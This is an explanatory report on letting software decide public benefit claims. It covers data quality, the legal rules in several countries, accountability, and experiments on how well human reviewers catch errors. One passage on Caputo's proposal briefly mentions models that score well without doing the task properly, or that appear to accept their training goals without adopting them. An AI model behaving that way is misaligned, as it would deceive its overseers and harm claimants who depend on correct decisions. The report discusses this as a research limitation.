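The interviewees agreed that readiness depends on the dataset and its use, which is a good reason not to set a universal limit. An error rate that hardly matters in a traffic forecast could be intolerable in pension refusals. Departments are supposed to define what "accurate" and "complete" mean for their own context, but nothing requires a service to set its own limit before its staff stop checking cases. An agency could name an owner for its earnings data, document the matching fault and answer the checklist honestly, and still have the wrong record attached to 3% of its claims.

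The guidelines were not written as a test for unsupervised decisions, and in places they assume that somebody is checking. They recommend keeping a human in the loop for data taken from documents, images and free text. This includes data from Rosa Hale's pension letter, which software misread when nobody was checking.

### What audits and surveys found

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, that government data was too often of poor quality and hard to get out of legacy systems. The committee's report, *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), gives the department's estimate that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024. The department counts a system as legacy if it is unsupported, no longer cost-effective or too risky.

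The government had promised a repair plan for each of its 72 highest-risk legacy systems, but 21 of them (29%) still had no funding for repairs. The committee also cited a survey by the National Audit Office, which audits central government. Of the 87 public bodies that replied, 62% named access to good-quality data as a barrier to using AI.

These figures don't measure how many records are wrong. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises a letter that Emran Mian, DSIT's top official, sent the committee in February. According to the summary, DSIT rates legacy systems on seven criteria, including expired supplier contracts, missing skills and known security weaknesses, but none directly measures whether the data is correct. An unsupported system from the 1990s may hold excellent pension records, and bad records may have been copied into a new one. Age still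 matters because old systems are harder to connect, so copies of their data go out of date, and because they may not keep the history an official needs to explain a decision.

DSIT's 2024 data on legacy systems also leaves out the NHS, the police and local councils, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Some of the bodies DSIT asked never replied. The parts of government that DSIT left out make many decisions about individuals, including decisions on housing-benefit claims like Hale's.

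The government accepted all of the committee's recommendations on legacy systems and data in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), but then missed several of its own deadlines. It had promised that by January 2026 it would work out how to measure the cost of legacy systems and track the money set aside for repairs. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) records that in May 2026 Mian postponed both to autumn, partly because the department had needed time to find enough staff and money. DSIT's *Understanding our digital systems* shows that collecting fuller data on legacy technology was also delayed, from June to autumn.

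DSIT suspended its legacy reporting in 2025 because of the burden on departments, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). As a result, central records don't show whether the share has risen or fallen in the two years since the 28% estimate.

The government has made some progress on funding. The committee had heard that departments too often spent repair money on other things. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the Treasury and the Government Digital Service were monitoring that money and could step in to stop departments from diverting it. In October 2026 the government promised an action plan by the end of the year for a taskforce on modernising old systems, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).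 The government declined to identify the public bodies that had not yet adopted basic data hygiene, though that list would be very useful to a department that wants to rely on another body's records.

In June 2026 the National Audit Office warned that outdated systems and poor data were also holding back financial management across government (Public Finance, *Legacy systems and data issues undermining financial management*, 2026).

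International figures are broader but contain even less information about individual records. In the OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026), 23 of 36 member countries (64%) reported having formal standards for assessing data quality. A country can have such standards without publishing any results, although Global Government Forum describes the figure as the share of countries that "reported on data quality". The survey covers only central government and has no data for Germany or the United States. The answers are also slightly old. The OECD collected them in the first half of 2025 and asked about 2023 and 2024, according to The Living Library's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index*.

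Of the same 36 countries, 34 have standards for privacy compliance and 30 have guidance on sharing data within the public sector. At least seven countries therefore tell their agencies how to share data but have no formal standard for judging its quality. The OECD suggests that governments deal first with areas where the law requires action. On average, 63% of public institutions are connected to their country's data-exchange system.

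A government can have data standards and still have poor data. The OECD lists the UK among the countries with standards in nearly every area of data management, but in the same period DSIT told MPs that government data was often poor.

The Capgemini Research Institute's *Data foundations for government* (2025) surveyed 350 public bodies around the world between December 2024 and January 2025. Two people answered for each body, one from its IT or data staff and one from a department that delivers its work. They rated their organisation's maturity in seven areas:

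| Area | Share of bodies rated "very mature" |
|---|---|
| Identifying and collecting data | 23% |
| Processing data, including quality checks | 15% |
| Setting rules for managing data | 14% |
| Using data in core work | 12% |
| Infrastructure and tools | 10% |
| Data culture | 9% |
| Data and AI skills | 7% |

Only 8% had fully deployed their data-sharing projects. Just 20% of local bodies were at least rolling such projects out, compared with 54% of national ones.

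Capgemini has a commercial interest in these results, as it does in the Forum's readiness scores. Its report recommends that governments invest in cloud-based data infrastructure. It also treats slow progress in moving data to the cloud as a lack of readiness, although an organisation can keep accurate records on its own computers. The low ratings are still believable, because they come from the organisations themselves and match what UK officials told MPs.

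In the survey, 21% of the bodies said they had the data they needed to train and fine-tune AI models. The other 79% are not necessarily unready for AI, because an agency that buys a ready-made model may not need to train anything. Having training data also doesn't make an agency ready to let software decide cases. A tax office could have millions of old returns to train a model on and still match a taxpayer to the wrong return.

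### Can AI models repair the data?

Many of these figures come from 2024 and early 2025, and AI models have improved greatly since then. *The Agentic State* argues that an agent can make sense of messy records. If so, governments may not have to clean them up first.

The UK government's AI team, i.AI, reported in guidelines that AI often creates usable data by turning old material into structured formats. Projects have converted legislation and case law this way, and have used image-reading software to digitise planning documents and historical maps. However, the government gives no error rates for this work, and there is time to find a mistake in a digitised map before anyone loses money they need for rent.

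Beyond the Vote reports that DSIT tested AI tools for repairing old code with DEFRA, and the tools did nine months of work in four weeks. DEFRA's teams then carried on without DSIT's help, and the pilots expanded to four more organisations. If that speed holds elsewhere, governments could replace legacy systems much sooner than their past record suggests. But the new systems would inherit the old records, including errors such as wrong dates of birth. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026) that the coming action plan aims to use AI and automation to improve data quality.

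How far a model can repair faulty data depends on the fault. A model that reads the whole file could detect that the payslip and the tax record name different employers, and fatigue would not affect its checking. It could also detect that two agencies define income differently, if someone has written the definitions down. But it cannot tell from last month's record that a claimant lost a job yesterday. An agent could ask the claimant, as a good caseworker would, and hold the case until the answer arrives.

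The danger is that a model fills the gap with a plausible figure instead. The guidelines advise keeping the original record unchanged when AI produces a structured version of it. A reviewer can then compare the two and see what the model altered. The guidelines also advise keeping decisions reversible.

Even a good repair tool would leave work for officials. Suppose a model checks the million claims and catches 90% of the 30,000 mismatches, but also wrongly flags 5% of the 970,000 sound claims. Officers would have to open 75,500 files, about a third of which would contain a real mismatch. The model would miss the other 3,000 mismatches, so about 0.3% of the claims that nobody reads would contain one, down from 3%. An agency could test whether a model performs this well by planting known faults in old cases, then counting how many faults the model and its own officers each catch, and how many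 sound claims each wrongly flags.

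## What the law requires, and who answers for a decision no official made

Even an agency with perfect records needs legal permission before its software can settle a claim alone. Whether the law allows this depends in Canada on how much harm the decision could do, in Germany mostly on whether an official would have had a choice to make, and in Finland on who wrote the rules the software follows. Britain removed most of its restrictions in February 2026 and now relies on people to challenge decisions afterwards.

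### Canada's four impact levels

Federal departments in Canada follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Its requirements depend on a system's impact level, which is set by the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire. According to the Secretariat, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The levels range from I, for decisions with little or no impact and only brief effects, to IV, for decisions with very serious, irreversible effects.

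Under the directive's 2023 text, software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process and a human must make the final decision. Other safeguards increase with the level. A level I system needs no expert review or public notice, while a department using a level II system must consult at least one qualified expert and tell people in plain language that software is involved. A level III system needs approval from the department's top official, and a level IV system from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

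The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person whom the department's head names, is responsible for all of this, including checking the data, monitoring results and explaining decisions. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. But the directive is an instruction to departments and gives claimants no right to compensation.

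The Government of Canada explains in its guide that the directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a person at the end of the process. European law works differently.

### The EU's general rule and national laws

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. A benefits agency usually has no contract with claimants, and people who need money for rent can hardly refuse consent freely. The agency therefore needs a law that authorises the automation and protects claimants' rights. The agency answers for the decision as the "controller" of the data and can owe compensation if it causes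 harm by breaking the regulation.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, which gives agencies a reason to add a reviewer who never changes the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 this way in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 22 could still change, because the European Commission proposed restructuring it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states appeared to have dropped that change from their draft. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*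 reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no room for judgement in applying the law. An authority can meet these conditions when it works out a fee from a fixed table, but not when it decides whether to waive the fee out of fairness. It must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and the software would miss. The authority is responsible for the result as it would be for an official's decision, and people can usually challenge it by filing an objection and then going to court.

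German law has separate rules for benefits and taxes, which allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Under both versions, whether a decision may be automated depends on the kind of case, not on the damage an error could do. A refusal that follows from simple arithmetic may therefore qualify for full automation even if somebody loses their home as a result.

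Under a 2023 amendment to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, software may decide a case only if no part of it requires case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance based on the applicable law, which excludes models that learn their rules from data. Anyone who receives an unfavourable decision must be able to ask for a free review by a person. The authority must disclose that software made the decision, document the rules, watch for errors and approve each automated procedure in a formal decision. Officials remain legally liable for how the procedure works, even though none of them handled the case.

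The EU AI Act will add duties for AI that public authorities use to grant, refuse, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. The agency must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each claim beforehand, so a human on the loop could be enough. The act is also not meant to cover software that only follows rules people wrote, so most fixed-rule automation falls outside it.

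Article 14 does not apply to these systems yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force six days earlier. That regulation moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review warns organisations not to treat the delay as a broad pause in regulation.

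### Britain's right of challenge

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These are part of the UK version of the GDPR, which still has its European title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

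A public body may now let software alone make most significant decisions about people, as long as it has a lawful basis for using their data. It must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it, and let them contest the result. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

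Stricter rules protect "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Software alone may not make a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the person explicitly consents or another legal condition is met. For a public body, that condition is usually that a law requires or authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest. An agency using software alone to decide disability benefits would normally need to meet it.

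The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removes an existing right for every decision that doesn't use special category data. The objection is fair, because people who once had a right to a human decision must now ask for one afterwards. The practical difference may be smaller for central government benefits, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make the minister's decisions if an officer was responsible for operating it. Public bodies already use automated decisions in welfare eligibility checks and fraud detection, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment*.

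The British rules apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. Ministers can define that phrase further by regulation, with Parliament's approval. The regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on it in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). Human review should be meaningful, timely and competent, according to Shoosmiths.

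Police and other law-enforcement bodies have parallel rules. According to *Automated individual decisionmaking* (2018), those rules count a decision's legal effect only if it is adverse. The general rules count any legal effect, so they also protect a person whose claim the software grants.

### US federal agencies

The main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum it replaced, M-24-10, required public consultation, notice and human consideration of adverse decisions, according to Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. An agency must test the system first, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight and,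 where appropriate, human review and an appeal.

The memorandum does not ban unsupervised decisions. Each agency is responsible for its own systems, and its chief AI officer can waive the minimum practices. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. The government was cutting its expert staff over the same period.

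The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits agencies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a government must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. A government still has that duty when it automates the decision.

### Where software alone may refuse a claim

The answer depends on the kind of software as well as the country.

| Rules | Fixed-rule automation | Statistical model or AI agent |
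|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Allowed at levels I and II; exempt if it only applies a clear legal criterion | Allowed at levels I and II |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Usually needs a law that authorises it and protects claimants | Same |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Generally not covered | Not banned, but people must be able to oversee and stop it |
| UK GDPR | Allowed with four safeguards; stricter for special category data | Same |
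| Germany's general rule | Needs legal permission and a decision without discretion | Same |
| Finland's 2023 law | Allowed without case-by-case judgement and with a free human review | Not allowed |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not covered | Not banned, but high-impact uses need the minimum practices |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, so an agency could legally use software that makes more mistakes than the officials it replaces. Canada and the United States require testing, which should expose such a system, but somebody still has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

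### One refused claim in Britain and Canada

Suppose Rosa Hale's council no longer sends refusals to an officer. The software misreads a £200 pension paid every four weeks as a weekly one and refuses the claim overnight.

The refusal is a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement, so Articles 22A to 22D apply. A pension amount is not special category data, and the council can normally rely on its public task of running the benefit as its lawful basis, so it may refuse the claim without involving an officer. The council must give Hale information about the decision and a way to object. If Hale asks for human intervention, an officer should open the file and may notice that the letter says "every four weeks".

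If the letter described an ill-health pension and the software used that fact, the decision would rest partly on health data, and the council would need Hale's explicit consent or a law that authorises the automation. A council that lets an AI model read whole letters may not know in advance which claims will fall under this stricter rule.

Suppose Hale applies to an invented Canadian federal rent scheme that uses the same software. At level II, the software may refuse the claim without an official. At level III, an official must make the final decision. The answers the department gave to a questionnaire months earlier therefore determine whether the file reaches an official.

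Level III seems to fit better when a pensioner could lose a flat, because it covers effects that are ongoing and difficult to reverse. But a department could argue that level II applies because it can repay missed rent support later. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, though it has to publish the results.

A wrong refusal could go uncorrected in either system. In Britain, nobody looks at the refusal unless Hale objects, and Hale may assume that the computer is right. In Canada at level III, an official might approve the refusal without reading the letter. Experiments are needed to show how often human reviewers catch such errors. In Britain, Hale could appeal to a tribunal and recover the missing benefit. The Canadian department would have to tell Hale about any existing way to challenge the refusal, but the directive does not create a new one.

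### What it takes to answer for a decision

An official who refuses a claim has the authority to do so from a law or a superior. The official can give reasons and leaves a file that a court can read, and the court knows which public body must correct a mistake. An agency that replaces the official with software has to provide all of this in another way.

In a 2018 Australian case, a taxpayer named Pintarich had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on a tax debt. A majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so Pintarich could not hold the tax office to it. Britain's 1998 act avoids this problem for social security by stating that a computer can make the decision and requiring an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation.

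AI agents complicate authority further because they can work across several organisations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to open a database, but not who was legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the power to authorise what it did. The standards also do not settle which instruction prevails if agents from two departments give conflicting ones.

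They propose a register that ties every agent to a responsible person or organisation, with legal limits that software checks before each action. They are promoting their own design, so their claim that states need something like it deserves caution. But the gap is real, because a log might show that an agent had access to Hale's pension records without showing who allowed it to refuse claims.

An organisation can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

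Reasons are easiest to get from fixed-rule automation, because the program can show which rule it applied and which figures it used. A language model can write a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached the result, or that cites evidence missing from the file. Caputo suggests checking each citation against the record and testing the stated reasons on similar cases. For example, the council could change the pension figure in Hale's claim and see whether the claim is still refused.

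An accurate explanation of a decision can be useful even when the decision is wrong. Hale could spot the mistake at once if the refusal letter included the line "your private pension is £200 a week". "Your income is too high" would describe what the software did just as accurately, but it would be much less helpful.

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on. It would explain whether people review the outputs, what data the system uses, how often it is wrong and for whom, and which officials are responsible. It would also log every change to the system. If a supplier updated the letter-reading model between Hale's refusal and appeal, the council could no longer find out why the old version failed without that log.

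An agency would have to give notice and an explanation when a software update substantially changed who gets approved or which facts matter, because such an update can change the agency's rules in practice even if the written rules stay the same. Courts would judge whether the agency had audited the system properly, instead of trying to evaluate the algorithm themselves.

The proposal would add a lot of paperwork, an objection Caputo partly accepts. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight might grow more slowly than the number of decisions. If audits become more expensive as fast as the models become more complex, the proposal fails by its own standard. Nobody has tried it on a large scale, so its costs are unknown.

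Correcting Hale's award would not fix the letter reader, so someone also needs the power to stop the system, find the other affected cases and pay those people what they are owed. Whoever does this also needs access to the software, which a supplier may want to keep secret. Canada's directive requires departments to keep every released version of purchased software and to secure the right to test it for audits and court cases.

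### Can automated decisions be legitimate?

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, argued in 2021 that automation can undermine the justification for giving agencies power. Legislatures delegate decisions to agencies largely because officials have expertise and can exercise judgement. An agency that hands those decisions to software it does not understand gives up part of that justification. The failures Calo and Citron catalogue, as Abiri summarises them, include unexplained refusals and records too sparse for a court to review. Agencies also changed policy by updating models, without the public consultation that a new rule would need.

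Cary Coglianese and David Lehr had been more optimistic in 2017, arguing that agencies could use machine learning within existing US administrative law, under certain conditions. Officials have to state precisely what a model should predict or optimise, and they can defend that choice in court and publish how they tested the model. Courts do not require a complete account of a human official's thinking, so they need not require one for a model.

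These positions are closer than they first appear. Calo and Citron examined what happened when agencies automated badly, while Coglianese and Lehr described what agencies would have to do to automate lawfully. They differ more on whether agencies are likely to meet those conditions, and the record of failures better supports Calo and Citron on that point.

Coglianese and Lehr's argument predates general-purpose AI models and is harder to apply to agents built on them. A tax office that trains its own model to predict late payment chooses the model's objective, but if it buys a general-purpose model, the supplier has already trained it for many other purposes. Officials can write instructions for that model, but they can't point to one stated objective that explains its behaviour.

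Caputo argues that AI could eventually need less procedural oversight than officials do. Administrative law relies on hearings, records and written reasons partly because nobody can inspect an official's motives. Training can shape an AI system's objectives more directly than salaries and discipline shape a person's. If researchers could verify that a system pursued the goals in the statute and used only legally relevant facts, some of these procedures would become unnecessary. Other AI systems could also check every decision, while human auditors can check only a sample.

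He calls this the more speculative part of the article and lists reasons it might not work. Models sometimes learn to score well without doing the task properly, or appear to accept their training goals without adopting them. Methods for inspecting a model's reasoning give limited insight into large models. Procedures also let people take part in decisions, and that participation would matter even if the software were perfect.

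In Hale's claim, the system reading the letter could have exactly the right goal and still mistake four weeks for one. Better alignment would reduce the need to check a system's goals, but the council would still have to check whether it had read the letter correctly.

Abiri objects that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also care about who made the rules, whether they can understand the reasons and whether they can challenge the result. Abiri's main evidence is social media, which gave people far more ways to publish, yet many still do not accept the companies' power over speech. The comparison supports the general point but overstates the problem for governments, because a benefits agency acts under laws that an elected parliament passed. Abiri's proposals are still practical, and include short letters with plain reasons, public logs of rule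 changes, and an impartial review of contested decisions.

### Who oversees agents inside a public body?

Legal duties help only if someone in the agency can carry them out. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials about how their agencies oversee digital projects. Three worked for federal agencies, two for state agencies and one for a municipality.

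The officials said oversight mostly happened at fixed points. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility reviewed a project when it started, used new data or moved to another stage, and some could veto it. After approving a project, the units generally stopped monitoring it. Oversight was well established only where a law required it, and just one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

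Relations between project teams and compliance units were often adversarial. Some teams scaled back their plans before showing them to the compliance units, to avoid long disputes. Projects went better when compliance experts joined the team building the system.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that this arrangement does not suit AI agents, which act continuously and across departments. A data protection officer who approves an agent in January will not see it start using a new database in March. The researchers recommend moving much of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents, while keeping some central control. They also want monitoring tools that describe an agent's actions in terms a caseworker understands, and a way to pass cases to people when old systems hide part of the process.

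But the officials also said that staff outside digital units had limited technical skills and heavy workloads. Giving them agents to supervise could add to the work that automation was supposed to reduce. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that agents may influence the judgement of the people who oversee them.

Six interviews can reveal problems but are too few to show how common they are. The officials had all taken a course on AI in the public sector that the lead author coordinated, so they probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues. German agencies also have their own legal traditions. The main conclusion depends little on the sample, though, because in any country approval at fixed points would be a poor match for a system that acts all day.

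### How many governments have the controls

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports which controls on government AI were in place in 36 member countries.

| Control | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Required risk assessment before deployment | 14 | 39% |
| Internal committee that reviews AI use | 12 | 33% |
| Audits after deployment | 11 | 31% |
| Law or formal standard on algorithmic transparency | 11 | 31% |
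| Channel for citizens' feedback or complaints | 8 | 22% |
| Accountability framework for misuse or errors of generative AI | 7 | 19% |
| Open register of algorithms | 6 | 17% |

Like the OECD's figures on data standards, these cover 2023 and 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States. Some countries have since added controls. In late 2025, for instance, Australia began requiring impact assessments for certain uses of AI. The AI Act should also raise the European figures once its main duties apply.

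Even so, the figures are low for the controls that matter most when nobody checks cases beforehand. Only six of the 36 countries had an open register, so at most six could have combined one with risk assessments, audits and a complaint channel. A country also counts as having a control even if some of its agencies ignore it.

Registers also vary in what they reveal. According to the OECD, the Dutch register lists more than 1,300 algorithms and the British one has 131 records, but these totals don't show that the Dutch government uses ten times as many. Only Australia, Canada and Estonia require agencies to report their AI uses to a central list, so most governments may not know how many systems they have.

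Many more countries have bodies that give advice. Thirty of the 36 had an oversight or advisory body for AI, and 27 of those 30 produced guidelines or codes of conduct. Audits and enforcement were less common. The OECD warns that review committees achieve little if they can only advise, and that badly designed audits can create false confidence.

Only ten countries had measured the financial or other effects of any AI use in government, although half said that evidence of possible savings influenced their decisions to adopt it.

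The 28 countries without a feedback or complaint channel for AI may still let people appeal against individual decisions. An appeal can get one claimant's money back, but the tribunal sees only the cases people bring to it. If most claimants whose pension letters were misread never appeal, the tribunal may take years to notice that they share the same problem.

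## Tests of AI reliability and of the human check it would replace

Many rules on automated decisions rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, either before a decision takes effect or after someone complains. How well this protects claimants depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch and how many new ones they make. An agency that wants to stop checking cases should therefore compare the system's error rate with and without human review.

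### Error with and without a reviewer

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. Reviewers catch and correct a share *c* of those errors, but they also wrongly overturn a share *h* of the results that were right. Then:

Supervised error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they add.

If a benefits system decides 2% of claims wrongly, it makes 2,000 mistakes in 100,000 claims. Reviewers who catch half of those mistakes but wrongly overturn 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions will fix 1,000 mistakes and add 980. That leaves 1,980 wrong decisions, or 1.98%, so paying officials to review all 100,000 claims reduces the total by only 20.

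The same reviewers would be worth much more, or do real damage, with a different system.

| System's own error rate | Error rate after the same review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.90% |
| 5% | 3.45% |
| 2% | 1.98% |
| 1% | 1.49% |
| 0.5% | 1.25% |

Suppose a system has an error rate of *e*, and reviewers correct a share *c* of its wrong decisions but wrongly change a share *h* of its right ones. Review then reduces errors only if *c*/*h* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a 2% error rate, that threshold is 49, and these reviewers barely exceed it with a ratio of 50. With a 0.5% error rate, the threshold is 199, and the same reviewers more than double the number of errors. An agency therefore can't assume that a check that worked on an older, less accurate system will still be useful after an upgrade.

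The formula counts every error equally, though errors often differ in how much harm they do. If officers review only refusals, as Rosa Hale's council did at first, their own mistakes mostly result in payments to people who were not entitled to them, while catching a wrongful refusal may save someone's home. Replacing 1,000 wrongful refusals with 980 overpayments would barely lower the error rate, but most people would still consider it an improvement.

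The formula also covers only individual cases. An officer who sees three misread pension letters in one week can report the fault, and fixing it may protect thousands of people whose files the officer never opens. A person can also listen to a claimant who missed a deadline because of a hospital stay and may deserve an exception, but the formula would count a refusal as correct if the software had applied the deadline as written. The formula also leaves out cost and delay, and a tenant can fall into arrears while waiting for a review.

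A person's *c* and *h* depend on the task, the time available and the design of the screen, so an agency has to measure them in its own office.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Green (2021) compared 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the policies help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. Green proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before using the algorithm. In practice, the agency would have to estimate *c* and *h* first.

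Experiments on automation bias give some support to this pessimism, but the results depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them unfamiliar work such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used specialists doing work from their own field. Three other studies with a similar design found bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

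Figures from the general public therefore probably overstate how often a trained official would accept a wrong result. But an official with a daily quota of files, like an online worker paid by the task, has a reason to work quickly.

Training and selection seem to affect how often people follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. But people could see the answer in these cases, so the figures are weak evidence of how a reviewer would handle an obscure benefits rule.

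Making corrections easier also helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many offices could introduce that extra effort by accident, by using a system that lets an official approve a result in one click but requires a written justification to change it.

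### A trial with food-stamp caseworkers

People applying for food stamps (SNAP) in the United States often get help from caseworkers at nonprofit organisations. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot would affect the advice these caseworkers give. Between May and July 2025, they recruited 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles, with four years' experience on average, and gave each 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules.

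The researchers took the topics from federal records of mistakes in real SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older client on Social Security can, but a younger client who is not legally disabled cannot.

A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside each question. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so they could set each chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels.

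| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the less accurate chatbots helped on average, but caseworkers with the best ones still scored about 20 percentage points lower than the chatbots alone. Those caseworkers got about 24% of their answers wrong, and the chatbots' own errors can account for at most four points of that, so the caseworkers must have rejected at least a fifth of the correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, they got 35% of answers wrong even when every suggestion was right.

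As a group, the caseworkers also deferred to the chatbot too much on subjects they knew and too little on subjects they didn't. On easy questions, the ones they answered best without help, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. A training course that simply told people to trust the software less would make them defer even less on subjects they didn't know.

A real chatbot, built by a company called Nava to advise these caseworkers, answered 85% of the study's questions correctly on its own. Caseworkers who had help from simulated chatbots of roughly the same quality answered fewer correctly.

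This is evidence against assuming that human review always makes decisions safer, but it doesn't show that the chatbot should decide claims. An error rate of 15% would be far too high in a benefits office. The questions were deliberately hard, and the caseworkers could not use a search engine or another chatbot. These caseworkers cover many programmes, whereas government staff who decide SNAP claims get more training in its rules. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check, although excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

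### Where human judgement helped

A software fault in Allegheny County's family screening tool created a test that researchers could not ethically have set up. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline use the tool's risk score when deciding whether to investigate. After the tool launched in August 2016, some of its inputs were wrong, often appearing as zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

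De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, but around 30% when it was correct or too high. The investigations mostly supported the workers' decisions, as more than half of the underrated families they sent for investigation later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The workers had used other information to compensate for many of the errors.

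Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the cases it scored as riskiest for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers dropped 43% of the cases that the tool had marked by mistake, but they dropped 34% of all marked cases, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked cases at random. Dropping a correctly marked case was not always an error, because the score left out what the caller had said.

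De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could hear the call and look at the original records, which were often right when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. The tool didn't explain its score, which might have encouraged them to look for themselves. The study doesn't show which reason mattered most. If it was prior experience, the check will weaken as those workers retire and the county hires people who have always worked with a score.

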